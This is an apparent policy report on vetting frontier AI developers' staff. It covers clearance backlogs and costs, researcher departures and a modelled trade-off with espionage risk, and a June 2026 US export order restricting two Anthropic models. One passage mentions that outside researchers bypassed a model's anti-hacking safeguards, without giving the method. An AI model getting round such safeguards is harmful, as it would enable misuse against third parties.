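In fiscal 2025, DCSA conducted 426,400 Secret investigations, 142,800 Top Secret investigations and 423,300 suitability investigations, which check whether people are fit for government work, or about 83,000 a month in total. Dividing the June 2026 backlog of 121,000 by that rate gives an estimated wait of about 44 days. The actual averages were 57 days for Secret and 82 for Top Secret, so the estimate is roughly right but too low for Top Secret cases, which take far more work. Using DCSA's advertised total of more than 2.6 million investigations a year would give a wait of only 17 days, because about 1.6 million of those are quick criminal-history checks.

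The formula assumes that DCSA closes cases at a steady rate and roughly in order. It works better for developers' staff if Top Secret cases are treated as a separate queue, since the work is so different from that on Secret cases. For the year from October 2026, DCSA charges customers outside the Pentagon $5,890 for a standard Top Secret investigation and $455 for a Secret one (DCSA, 2025). It closes about 11,900 Top Secret cases a month.

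If several developers together put forward 5,000 eligible employees on the same day, they would add 5,000 ÷ 11,900 = 0.42 months, or about 13 days, to the wait for anyone who applied after them. The table repeats this calculation for a smaller group and for a much larger one that might include staff at cloud and chip companies. The last column uses the Pentagon's price of $6,240, which includes adjudication.

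| New Top Secret cases | Share of a year's Top Secret cases | Added wait | Cost of vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.4% | 5 days | $12 million |
| 5,000 | 3.5% | 13 days | $31 million |
| 20,000 | 14% | 51 days | $125 million |

Staff at a few developers would therefore mostly wait in the existing backlog without adding much to it. Five thousand new cases would equal a quarter of the backlog's growth between March and June 2026. The fee is also tiny compared with eight months of a researcher's pay, and the government normally covers it for contractors.

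The example could understate the delay in two ways. AI researchers' cases would probably be harder than average, and if each took twice as much work, the added wait would double. The cases would also be concentrated around San Francisco, where a sudden need for thousands of interviews could overwhelm local investigators, although DCSA plans to make virtual interviews the default, which would let staff elsewhere share the work. Even with both problems, 5,000 cases should add only weeks to the wait. But 20,000 difficult cases, from vetting the staff of the wider AI supply chain, could add more than three months for everyone who needs a Top Secret clearance, including people at the Pentagon and its contractors.

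### Delays before and after the queue

A private company can spend longer becoming eligible to request clearances than its employees spend waiting for them. It first needs a facility clearance, which a government agency or cleared contractor must sponsor. The sponsor needs a reason, normally a classified contract. DCSA then examines the company's ownership and foreign investors, and the senior managers who control it must get clearances too. The ownership review could be difficult for developers that have raised money from Gulf state funds.

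A developer that waited 18 months for its facility clearance, as Anthropic did, would need more than two years in total to clear its first ordinary researcher. One case is a weak basis for an average, and the government could move faster if it wanted a developer cleared. DCSA is also short of staff on the facility side. In fiscal 2023 it completed about a third of the security reviews of cleared companies that it should have done, according to k4i's *DOD Has Known About the DCSA Workforce Gap for Years*, an unsigned summary of a GAO report.

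To clear the staff of a developer without classified contracts, the government would have to give the company classified work, classify its model weights or change the rules on whom agencies can sponsor.

An applicant's history abroad slows the investigation itself. An investigator can phone a former manager in Seattle the same day, but may have no safe or reliable way to check a job in Wuhan. DCSA charges $990 more when a case requires coverage abroad, and the Pentagon automatically runs an extra screening when an applicant's form shows a foreign link. DCSA doesn't publish separate times for these cases, so the estimate above for the slowest tenth, about a year from start to finish, is a reasonable guess for a naturalised researcher with close family in China.

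Mistakes on the form also cause delays. DCSA rejected 2.9 percent of submissions in spring 2026 for problems such as missing fingerprints, and rejections took an average of 12.5 days to fix. People with many foreign addresses and relatives have to fill in more entries, so they have more chances to make a mistake.

A clearance doesn't always transfer when its holder changes jobs. Within the Pentagon, accepting someone who is already cleared takes about two days. An intelligence agency may repeat much of the process, and the intelligence community warns applicants that an existing clearance may not shorten it. GAO could not establish how often agencies honour each other's clearances because the data were too poor. An unresolved continuous-vetting alert can also block a move to a new contract, and companies complained to DCSA in 2026 that they had no reliable timeline for resolving these alerts.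 Hiring cleared engineers from a defence contractor would save a developer months in many cases, but the developer should check each person's status first.

### Fast tracks

The most detailed proposals for speeding up clearances for AI specialists come from the Institute for Law & AI, which studied how the government could bring in outside experts during an emergency, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights. It found that a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence six months to more than a year. Its recommendations include:

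- a faster pathway that agencies could activate in a crisis, with money for more investigators
- wider use of interim clearances, and agencies accepting each other's decisions
- shorter look-back periods or more waivers for past drug use
- a national reserve corps of AI experts whom the government would clear in advance

The institute designed these measures for a limited number of people on short government assignments, so a developer would need to adapt them for its permanent staff. The reserve corps is still a useful model, because a developer could plan around the eight-month wait by choosing a small group of citizens to clear well before it needs them.

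DCSA already offers priority service on Top Secret investigations at a price about 8 percent higher. Moving 5,000 AI staff to the front of the queue would delay everyone behind them by about 13 days, and other applicants might reasonably object. The government's own cybersecurity agency had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances in September 2026 (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

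Priority only shortens the time a file spends waiting for someone to pick it up. It doesn't speed up replies from foreign universities, and it would do little to shorten the whole process unless adjudicators also took these cases first.

Automation may help more with routine checks than with judgment calls. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that DCSA is using AI to make many small decisions and pass them to a human, which has cut some parts of background checks from months to hours. Judging what a foreign connection means is the hardest step to automate, and it is the question most likely to arise about AI researchers.

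According to *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (Sternstein, 2026), the Pentagon's inspector general found that two overseers were too few to vet 27,000 research awards for professors' ties to adversaries, mainly China, and the Pentagon now plans to have software do the screening. Under its rules, writing a paper with a scientist in China is not enough to deny someone funding, so a reviewer has to look at the professor's affiliations and sources of money. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, told Sternstein that automated tools are good at finding patterns in large datasets but that human analysts still have to assess context and intent. DCSA has far more staff than the office that vetted those awards, but it would need people who can tell an ordinary research collaboration from a worrying one, and it may have few of them.

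### Working during the wait

About 80 percent of workers going through federal vetting can start work before it is finished, on an interim clearance or a similar preliminary decision. That figure comes from about half the agencies and includes many jobs that involve no classified information. In spring 2026, the preliminary decision took 24 days on average in the tier that includes Top Secret. DCSA completed about 91,200 interim determinations for contractors in fiscal 2025, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

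Interim clearances would help AI researchers less than they help the average applicant, because an interim clearance depends on a security form that raises no concerns. If the form lists parents in Shanghai and a foreign bank account, the agency will often prefer to wait for the full investigation. The government's planned expansion of interim clearances also covers only the Secret level.

The average time lost per hire depends on how many new hires receive an interim decision. If 80 percent received one and started after 24 days, and the rest waited the full 243, the average delay would be 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 243, or about 68 days. If only half received one, it would be about 134 days, and if none did, it would be 243 days.

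These are delays in starting restricted work, so the loss also depends on what other work a person can do in the meantime. Someone hired to manage model weight storage might have little to do without access, but a researcher could study smaller models, write evaluations, work on published methods or use the company's main model through an interface. If she were half as productive as usual during a 134-day wait, the developer would lose about 67 days of her work. If the policy also restricted algorithmic insights, she could do much less, because she would be excluded from most discussion of the next model.

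In the first year, clearance times matter more for current employees than for new hires. A developer that suspended current employees' access until they were cleared would lose part of its whole research staff's work at once. If it let them keep working while DCSA investigated, it would lose little research time, but any spy already on the staff would keep access for another eight months to a year. It could shorten that period for the most sensitive jobs by submitting those employees for clearance first.

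## Estimating who would leave or refuse, and where they would go

A developer loses months of a researcher's work while she waits for a clearance, and all her future work if she resigns. Critics of vetting argue that a strict policy at one company could make American AI less secure overall. If Anthropic required a Top Secret-style investigation and its competitors did not, researchers who disliked the scrutiny or expected to fail would move to those competitors and take their knowledge of Anthropic's methods with them. Anthropic would have fewer good researchers, and a foreign intelligence service could look for the same secrets at a company that guards them less carefully.

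This argument assumes that competitors vet much less, that they pay about as well, and that many researchers dislike vetting enough to change jobs. It also applies better to algorithmic insights than to weights, since an engineer who resigns loses access to the weights but remembers which training methods worked.

### How much competitors vet

In *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that thousands of people had access to the developers' most important secrets, with almost no background checks. By that June, Google and OpenAI had begun to screen employees and job candidates more closely, and the investment firm Sequoia was urging some of the companies it backs to do the same, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. Anthropic and OpenAI now hire from the intelligence agencies.

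The commercial background checks that most technology companies use fall far short of a clearance investigation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a proposed research agenda for the field, rates them as insufficient against state-backed infiltrators. If one developer adopted intelligence-grade vetting today, people could get similar work much more easily at its competitors.

In April 2026, senators sent identical letters to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and two much smaller companies, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). The letters asked how each company vets and monitors people in privileged roles and how many Chinese nationals it employs. Comparable answers from all nine would be the best evidence on whether a researcher could avoid vetting by changing employer.

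### Pay and the ease of moving

Researchers already move between developers often. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the architecture behind most language models, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days later the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Kraus notes that top researchers' pay packages have reached nine figures, and that Meta reportedly offered one person a deal potentially worth more than $1 billion over six years. A competitor could easily match the pay of anyone it wanted to hire.

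A company can also lose more than one person's work with each departure. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes how frequent exits interrupt projects, unsettle the colleagues who remain and force companies to pay repeatedly to recruit from the same small group. If vetting drove out a respected team leader, some of the team might follow.

Noncompete clauses delay some of these moves. Google DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining a competitor for six to 12 months after they leave (Fortune, 2025). After a year, much of what a person knows about an unreleased model is out of date. But California does not enforce such clauses against ordinary employees, so a researcher in San Francisco can move to a competitor immediately. Shares that employees would forfeit by leaving early are usually a stronger reason to stay.

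A developer could pay people extra to accept vetting. Defence contractors often pay more for staff who already hold clearances, but that premium mostly reflects scarcity and the months of waiting the employer avoids. The people who receive it have also already agreed to vetting, so it is a poor guide to how much extra pay would persuade someone who objects. There is no published estimate of that amount for AI researchers. For illustration, a 10 percent premium on annual pay of $1 million would cost $10 million a year for 100 people with weight access and $200 million for a research staff of 2,000.

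### How strongly researchers object

No published survey has asked the staff of frontier AI developers whether they would accept intelligence-grade vetting. The closest evidence comes from the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that began in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. But it mostly pursued university scientists of Chinese origin, often for failing to disclose links to Chinese institutions in grant applications. The government openly investigated about 150 academics and charged two dozen. One of them was Gang Chen, an MIT engineering professor whose research group broke up after his arrest in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all the charges against him a year later, and the department retired the programme's name in early 2022.

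Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2023. Among the respondents:

- 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers
- 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States
- 45 percent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more
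- 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology

These figures probably overstate the fear. An advocacy group formed in response to Chen's case commissioned the survey, and the sample was not random, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues warn that the likely biases exaggerate the programme's effect. Investigations were also only part of the problem, since 83 percent of respondents had experienced insults outside work in the previous year.

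Of the 445 scientists who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 percent said they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. That fear is relevant to clearances because the questionnaire requires far more information than a grant application, and deliberately lying on it is a crime. A naturalised engineer worried about forgetting to list an old bank account in Nanjing might reasonably prefer an employer that doesn't ask about foreign accounts.

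Measures of behaviour show a smaller effect than the survey. Applications to the National Science Foundation fell by 17 percent overall between 2011 and 2020, and by 28 percent among Asian American scientists. The China Initiative could account for at most the 11-point gap, because most of the period came before it.

Scrutiny can also reduce the output of people who stay. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Afterwards, scholars who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences, and their papers had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study said the investigations had harmed their research, and two had lost NIH funding for several years.

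Vetting at an AI company would be less frightening than a criminal investigation, but it would reach every employee in a covered job. Some employees might object more to the accompanying restrictions than to the vetting questionnaire. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that under heavy security, researchers would see fewer results from other teams, have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and lose patience with constant interruptions. A developer could test whether employees object more to the restrictions by introducing background investigations before it restricts internal discussion, and by asking people who resign which of the two they minded.

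### Yao Shunyu's move to Google DeepMind

Yao Shunyu, a physicist who joined Anthropic in October 2024, is the clearest public example of a researcher who left a developer partly over its attitude to China. (Tencent employs a different AI researcher of the same name; see Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)*, 2026.) Yao resigned on 19 September 2025 and started at Google DeepMind ten days later.

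In a 2025 blog post, *My infant year as an AI researcher*, a researcher who left Anthropic attributed about 40 percent of his decision to strong disagreement with the company's "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that called China an adversarial nation. He said the rest was more complicated and mostly involved internal information he could not share. He also wanted experience at more than one AI company.

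Yao did not mention vetting, but his case is evidence that a company's public position on a country can help drive out a researcher from that country, and that a direct competitor will hire him almost at once. He believed that most of his colleagues also disagreed with the statement, but that can't be used to estimate how many of them considered resigning. A developer that introduced vetting while describing China as an enemy would probably lose more people than one that introduced the same checks for everyone without comment.

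### How many leave the country

Anthropic lost a researcher when Yao moved, but he stayed in the American industry, at least judging by his employer. Departures from the United States matter more for national policy, and there is better evidence about them.

Xie and colleagues searched a database of scientific papers for authors with Chinese surnames who first published from a US institution and later from one abroad. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that they found 19,955 such authors between 2010 and 2021. Annual departures rose from 900 to 2,621, including a 75 percent increase after 2018. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent.

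Departures were already growing before 2018, so the China Initiative cannot have caused the whole increase. If the 75 percent increase compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018, and the number had grown by roughly 6.6 percent a year since 2010. At that pace, about 1,800 would have left in 2021. The actual number was higher by about 800, or 45 percent. The pandemic, anti-Asian violence and China's growing research budgets probably account for some of that difference.

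These are large percentage changes in a low rate of departure. Xie and colleagues stress that the vast majority of Chinese American scientists prefer to stay. Among the top AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced, 13 of 100 left the United States in six years, or about 2.3 percent a year. Because the sample is small, the true six-year figure could plausibly be between 8 and 21 percent. A 45 percent increase in the annual rate would add about one percentage point, so a developer with 200 researchers of Chinese origin would lose roughly two more a year to other countries.

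Data on AI doctoral graduates also suggest that most people stay. Nine in ten Chinese students who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years, according to CSET data through 2018. IFP cites a survey of AI doctoral graduates in which one-third of those who had left called immigration constraints highly relevant to their decision. Most of the others presumably left mainly for jobs, family or other reasons that vetting would not affect.

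Researchers have reason to stay in the American industry because of its pay and because the United States has many more advanced chips than China. Neither advantage keeps them at a particular developer, since its main competitors also have money and chips. Both are also becoming weaker reasons to stay in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang note that a researcher who wanted to work at the frontier had few options in China five or ten years ago and now has several.

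The few who leave can matter a great deal. Of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to Chinese institutions, two founded companies, two took senior positions at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to China to start Moonshot AI. Its Kimi models are among the best open-weight models.

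A gloomier study, by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, traced the careers of 356 people credited on the seven main papers of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Eighty had worked or studied at a US institution, and most of those are now in China, as are most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States. These figures don't show how often researchers typically return, because those who stayed in the United States would rarely appear on a DeepSeek paper. The more useful finding is that 145 of the 271 authors with known careers had never worked or studied outside China. American vetting could send DeepSeek some valuable recruits, but the company does not depend on recruits from the United States.

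Departure figures also miss people who never come. US institutions employed 59 percent of the NeurIPS authors in the 2019 sample and 42 percent in 2022, while Chinese institutions' share rose from 11 to 28 percent. Kraus cites a survey of international students who planned to finish a doctorate and stay in the United States. Asked about a proposed four-year limit on student visas, 18 percent said they would definitely not have chosen the United States under that rule, and another 31 percent said they probably would not have. Hypothetical answers overstate what people do, but even a fraction of that effect would be larger than the extra departures estimated above. A developer can watch for this effect by comparing how many candidates decline its offers before and after it introduces vetting.

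### Qian Xuesen and Erdal Arıkan

People who warn about lost talent often cite Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the US military during the Second World War. In 1950 the FBI accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party, which he denied, and the Army revoked his clearance. He tried to leave for China, but the government detained him and then restricted his movements for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. In 1955 it deported him in a deal that also freed American airmen held in China, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (Donovan, 2026) calls such exclusions a cause of "strategic catastrophes".

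Qian's case shows how much damage a wrongful refusal can do, but it is a poor guide to the average effect of vetting. The US government arrested and expelled him, whereas a developer that denied someone access to model weights could offer them other work. China also had very few rocket engineers in 1955, so one expert could change what it was able to build. It now has thousands of capable AI researchers, so almost any single recruit would matter less.

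Donovan's other example is Erdal Arıkan, a Turkish engineer who studied in the United States and invented polar codes, a way of correcting errors in transmitted data. Donovan is clear that nobody doubted Arıkan's loyalties, although some retellings say American suspicion drove him away too. He returned to Turkey because the United States offered little support for long-term theoretical work, and he published polar codes there about two decades later. The paper was public, and the Chinese company Huawei developed the idea and helped make it part of the 5G mobile standard. No vetting policy would have changed this, although better research funding might have.

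Donovan, who worked on research security at the White House, also notes that when an agency refuses a scientist a grant on security grounds, the scientist still has the idea and now has a reason to look for money elsewhere, possibly from a hostile government. A developer that dismisses an employee who fails vetting creates the same problem, because she keeps everything she has learned. Moving her to less sensitive work for six months before she leaves would reduce the risk, since much of her knowledge would age in that time.

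### When departures would undo the security gain

A simple model can test the claim that vetting at one developer makes secrets less safe overall. Treat each researcher who knows a secret method as one unit of risk. Suppose that vetting removes a share *r* of the risk from those who stay, that a share *m* moves to competitors, and that each person who moves creates *k* units of risk there. The value of *k* rises if the competitor has weaker security or if she tells several new colleagues what she knows. Total risk per original researcher then changes from 1 to (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*) + *mk*, which is an improvement only if

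**m < r ÷ (r + k − 1)**

If vetting removes 30 percent of the risk and each departure creates two units of risk elsewhere, the policy reduces total risk as long as fewer than 23 percent of researchers leave for competitors. If each departure creates five units, the limit falls to 7 percent. If each departure creates five units and vetting removes only 10 percent of the risk, losing more than about 2.4 percent of researchers would increase total risk. The flight argument is therefore strongest when vetting is not very effective and the people who leave share what they know widely.

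Ordinary job changes weaken the argument, because a competitor may already have learned the method from someone who left for better pay, and one more arrival would then add little risk. But the model also assumes that the people who leave are no more dangerous than those who stay. A real spy has an unusually strong reason to resign before an investigation and apply to a competitor, in which case vetting would protect the first developer partly by moving the spy to another.

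### A range for departures

The table gives a planning range for the percentage of each group that would leave in the first year, beyond normal turnover, if only one developer adopted intelligence-grade vetting. All the figures are judgements.

| Group | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible citizens without close family in China | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Eligible citizens with close family in China | 5 | 10 | 25 |
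| Ineligible staff who keep most of their work | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Ineligible staff shut out of most frontier research | 30 | 50 | 80 |

The figures for citizens with family in China are based on the China Initiative evidence. The central estimate is close to the 11-point gap in grant applications, and the high estimate is a little over half of the 45 percent who wanted to avoid federal grants. Other citizens have less to fear from questions about foreign contacts.

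The estimates for ineligible staff have weaker support, because the scientists in the China Initiative studies mostly kept their jobs. The June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's foreign staff lasted less than three weeks, too short to learn much about resignations. But a researcher who turned down other offers in order to work on the best models is unlikely to stay long without access to them. Someone on a work visa would need a new employer to sponsor her, which competitors routinely do, and this might delay her departure by a few weeks or months.

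The number of departures therefore depends mostly on what work ineligible staff may still do. The earlier central estimate was that 53 percent of a developer's researchers could not be cleared. On that estimate, if the developer shut all of them out of frontier research, about 27 percent of its research staff would leave in a year. If it let them keep most of their work, about 5 percent would leave.

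### One rule for every developer

If every American developer applied the same vetting, nobody could avoid it by moving from Anthropic to OpenAI, so people who merely dislike vetting would stay. This is the main argument for an industry-wide standard. It adds to Aschenbrenner's point that no company wants to slow its own research while its competitors do not slow theirs. The blog AI Lab Watch argues that companies are not planning to adopt SL5 for the same reason.

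Work on such a standard has begun. More than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers, are contributing to the draft SL5 Standard, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. But a voluntary standard would leave each company with the same incentive to hold back that it has now. Making it binding would probably take legislation or conditions on government contracts, and those conditions would not bind a developer that doesn't want such contracts.

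Any binding rule must also define which companies it covers. If it applied only to the largest developers, researchers could move to well-funded start-ups that build similar models. If it covered every start-up, it could stop small companies from competing. A recent RAND report on how the government might regulate AI security lists barriers for small firms among the risks of overly strict requirements. It would be better to base coverage on what a company holds, such as the weights of models above a certain capability, than on headcount or revenue, because a team of 50 can own a model worth stealing.

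A common vetting standard across American developers would not bind foreign employers, and it would make them more attractive to some people. Suppose one developer shuts 100 researchers out of frontier work and 50 of them leave. Perhaps five of the 50 would go abroad if other American developers will hire them, but the number might be 15 if every American developer must turn them away. The rest would take jobs in universities or in parts of the industry that the rule does not cover. These numbers are guesses, but some increase in departures abroad is hard to avoid, since the rule closes the most attractive alternatives at home.

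A researcher who moved to London or Paris would still be working in an allied country, and Britain is already spending £54 million to recruit foreign scientists and engineers. The United States could limit losses to allies by agreeing on similar vetting with their governments, so that a French citizen cleared in Paris could work in San Francisco. China could not be part of such an agreement. For a Chinese researcher who could not be cleared anywhere in the West, the decision to stay would depend mainly on whether American companies could still offer her interesting work that did not require a clearance.

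## The June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's foreign staff

The departure rates above are mostly judgements, because no American developer has shut its foreign researchers out of frontier work for long. The closest thing to a test came in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreign persons, including those on its own staff. The order lasted 18 days.

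Anthropic released the models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners so they could find and fix weaknesses in software. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested about $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

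On Friday 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it transferred either model to any other country or to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement included deemed exports, so it applied to a French engineer in San Francisco as well as to a customer in Paris. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. That night Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

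The reasons officials gave concerned misuse by outsiders. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an official who said that another company's claim to have bypassed the safeguards had alarmed the administration, which had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Foreign employees lost access because export law treats them much like foreign customers. Since the order took no account of any employee's history, the episode is evidence about excluding people by nationality rather than about vetting.

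### Whether green-card holders lost access

Anthropic's statement described a ban on "any foreign national", including its own employees. In ordinary usage, that term covers everyone who is not a US citizen. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that only "US nationals" could keep access. If that were right, the order would have shut out green-card holders too.

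Lutnick's letter used a narrower term than Anthropic did. The passage Bloomberg quoted puts "foreign person" in quotation marks, as a defined legal term. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, one of the laws Lutnick relied on, does not count permanent residents as foreign persons, according to the copy of the statute on CustomsMobile. The export regulations also exclude them, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Permanent residents were therefore outside the order. Anthropic was probably just using its term loosely. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, notes that people often use the two terms as synonyms, and Lutnick himself wrote "foreign national employees" in a later letter.

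Rumours quickly circulated online that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, could not use the company's models. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, Karpathy holds a green card, so the order did not apply to him. Anthropic declined to confirm details about individual employees.

Anthropic has not published how many staff the order covered, but the estimates above allow a rough range. The central estimate was that 49 of every 100 researchers at a frontier developer are not citizens. If between a third and a half of those hold green cards, the order would have covered 25 to 33 of every 100. On the stricter reading of Katrina Mulligan's remark about OpenAI's research team, the figure there would be about 50. Either way, the order probably excluded fewer researchers than a clearance requirement would, since an estimated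 53 of every 100 could not be cleared. But Lutnick's order restricted far more of their work, because it stopped them from using the model, while a clearance rule for weight access would stop them from copying it.

### Checking nationality in 90 minutes

Anthropic said it had shut off every customer because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Fable 5 had gone out to hundreds of millions of customers, and consumer services rarely ask users for a passport. The order took effect the same evening, which left no time to start asking. This is strong evidence that a developer cannot apply a nationality rule to its customers overnight.

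It is weaker evidence about staff. Anthropic could probably have used its I-9 forms to sort its US workforce by citizenship and immigration status within days. It would have needed some care, because refugees tick the same box as people on work visas, although export law treats refugees as US persons. It would also have had to connect its personnel files to whatever system controls access to the models. Anthropic did not say publicly whether citizens on its staff kept using the two models internally, so nobody outside the company knows whether it tried to sort its staff this way.

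A developer preparing for a similar order could record each employee's export status alongside their access rights, then test how quickly it can revoke one group's access. The test would also show which projects would stall without that group, which is the most important information for estimating talent costs.

### How the government reopened access

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for three groups: organisations on an attached list, their foreign national employees, and Anthropic's own foreign national employees. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change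 the list at any time. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place until 30 June, when he withdrew the requirement for both models in a third letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

| Foreign persons affected | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | After 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
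| Anthropic's staff, using Mythos 5 | Licence needed | No licence | No licence |
| Anthropic's staff, using Fable 5 | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence |
| Staff of approved organisations, using Mythos 5 | Licence needed | No licence | No licence |
| Everyone else, using either model | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence |

The middle column shows that, for four days, an Indian engineer at Anthropic could lawfully use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one Anthropic had built for the public. Lutnick was loosening the rules one model at a time and seems not to have weighed how much harm a given employee could do.

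The 26 June letter is a more useful example of how officials might admit foreign staff. The government approved employers, and each approval covered the employer's staff. In the passage that Axios published, Lutnick set no condition about an employee's country, relatives or contacts. A Chinese citizen at an approved power company would have qualified, while a British citizen at an unlisted company would not. Approving employers is much faster than investigating thousands of individuals, but it relies on each employer to know whom it has hired.

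Anthropic's foreign staff were among the first to regain access, which suggests that officials did not see them as the main danger. The published settlement also suggests this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that, in more than 99 percent of cases, blocks the technique Amazon found. It also lists four commitments to the government, none of which concerns Anthropic's employees: early access for testing, faster sharing of information about safeguards, joint research, and work on a shared industry standard.

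### What happened inside the company

The fullest account of those weeks comes from *The New York Times*, which saw employees' private messages. *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (longform.social, 2026) summarizes its story. Managers were told to prepare customers for a possible disruption. Employees first heard that the problem was foreign companies gaining access, and later that someone had found a serious vulnerability. Six days after the order, most of the roughly 3,000 employees still had few answers and described themselves as in a holding pattern.

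The messages the newspaper quoted are mostly about clients, the planned share listing and whether the government was bullying the company. They give little evidence of how engineers on work visas felt about their own future there. Those engineers may have discussed that somewhere less visible than a company group chat.

No published account describes a project that stopped. Foreign staff could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which had been its strongest general model until that week. They lost access to the new models for only 12 weekdays. If that made a researcher a tenth less productive, she would have lost about 1.2 days of work.

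Some teams must have suffered more than that. Anthropic had to build and test the new filter for Fable 5 while the order was in force, when its foreign staff could not lawfully use the model without a licence. The company had doubled the team working on the model's safeguards in the month before launch. It would have had to do this work without that team's foreign members or obtain licences for them, and it has not disclosed which it did.

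The accounts also don't name anyone who resigned over the order, but that should not reassure a developer considering a permanent exclusion. The central estimate above was that half of the staff shut out of most frontier research would leave within a year. At an even pace, about 2.5 percent would leave in 18 days, and few people can find another job and resign that quickly. Anthropic's staff also expected the ban to end, since their chief executive was negotiating over it and the company had called it a misunderstanding. The episode would therefore have looked much the same from outside whether the true annual figure was 30 percent or 80 percent.

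### Alarm at other developers

The order named only Anthropic, but foreign researchers elsewhere had reason to worry. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, on a message that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent to staff that weekend. Kwon said OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government that companies must be free to recruit top people of any nationality to keep a lead in AI. He added that much was still unknown and that OpenAI was working out what the action meant for everyone else.

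Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but industry pushback kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that the president signed on 2 June, according to Just Security's account of reporting by The Information. A person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that in the days before Lutnick's letter, the industry had been working to ensure that foreign researchers could continue developing the most advanced models. Lutnick imposed a version of the ban on Anthropic alone ten days after the president signed the order.

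The evidence is too weak to conclude that officials used the June order to enact the same idea in another way. Both accounts rest on unnamed people, and OpenAI had an interest in how the story was told. The Amazon report also gave the government a separate reason to act, and the government let foreign staff back in as soon as it began to relax the controls. But the accounts show that some officials had considered excluding foreign employees as a policy in its own right, so developers should not assume that the June order was an accident that could not recur.

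Outside commentators predicted severe consequences if the rule spread. Albergotti thought it could make developing frontier models illegal, given how many foreigners work on them. That is too strong, because a developer could apply for licences or continue with its citizens and green-card holders, though they make up perhaps half to three-quarters of its researchers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected many Chinese-born researchers to return to China. The evidence on past departures makes that unlikely for a ban of less than three weeks.

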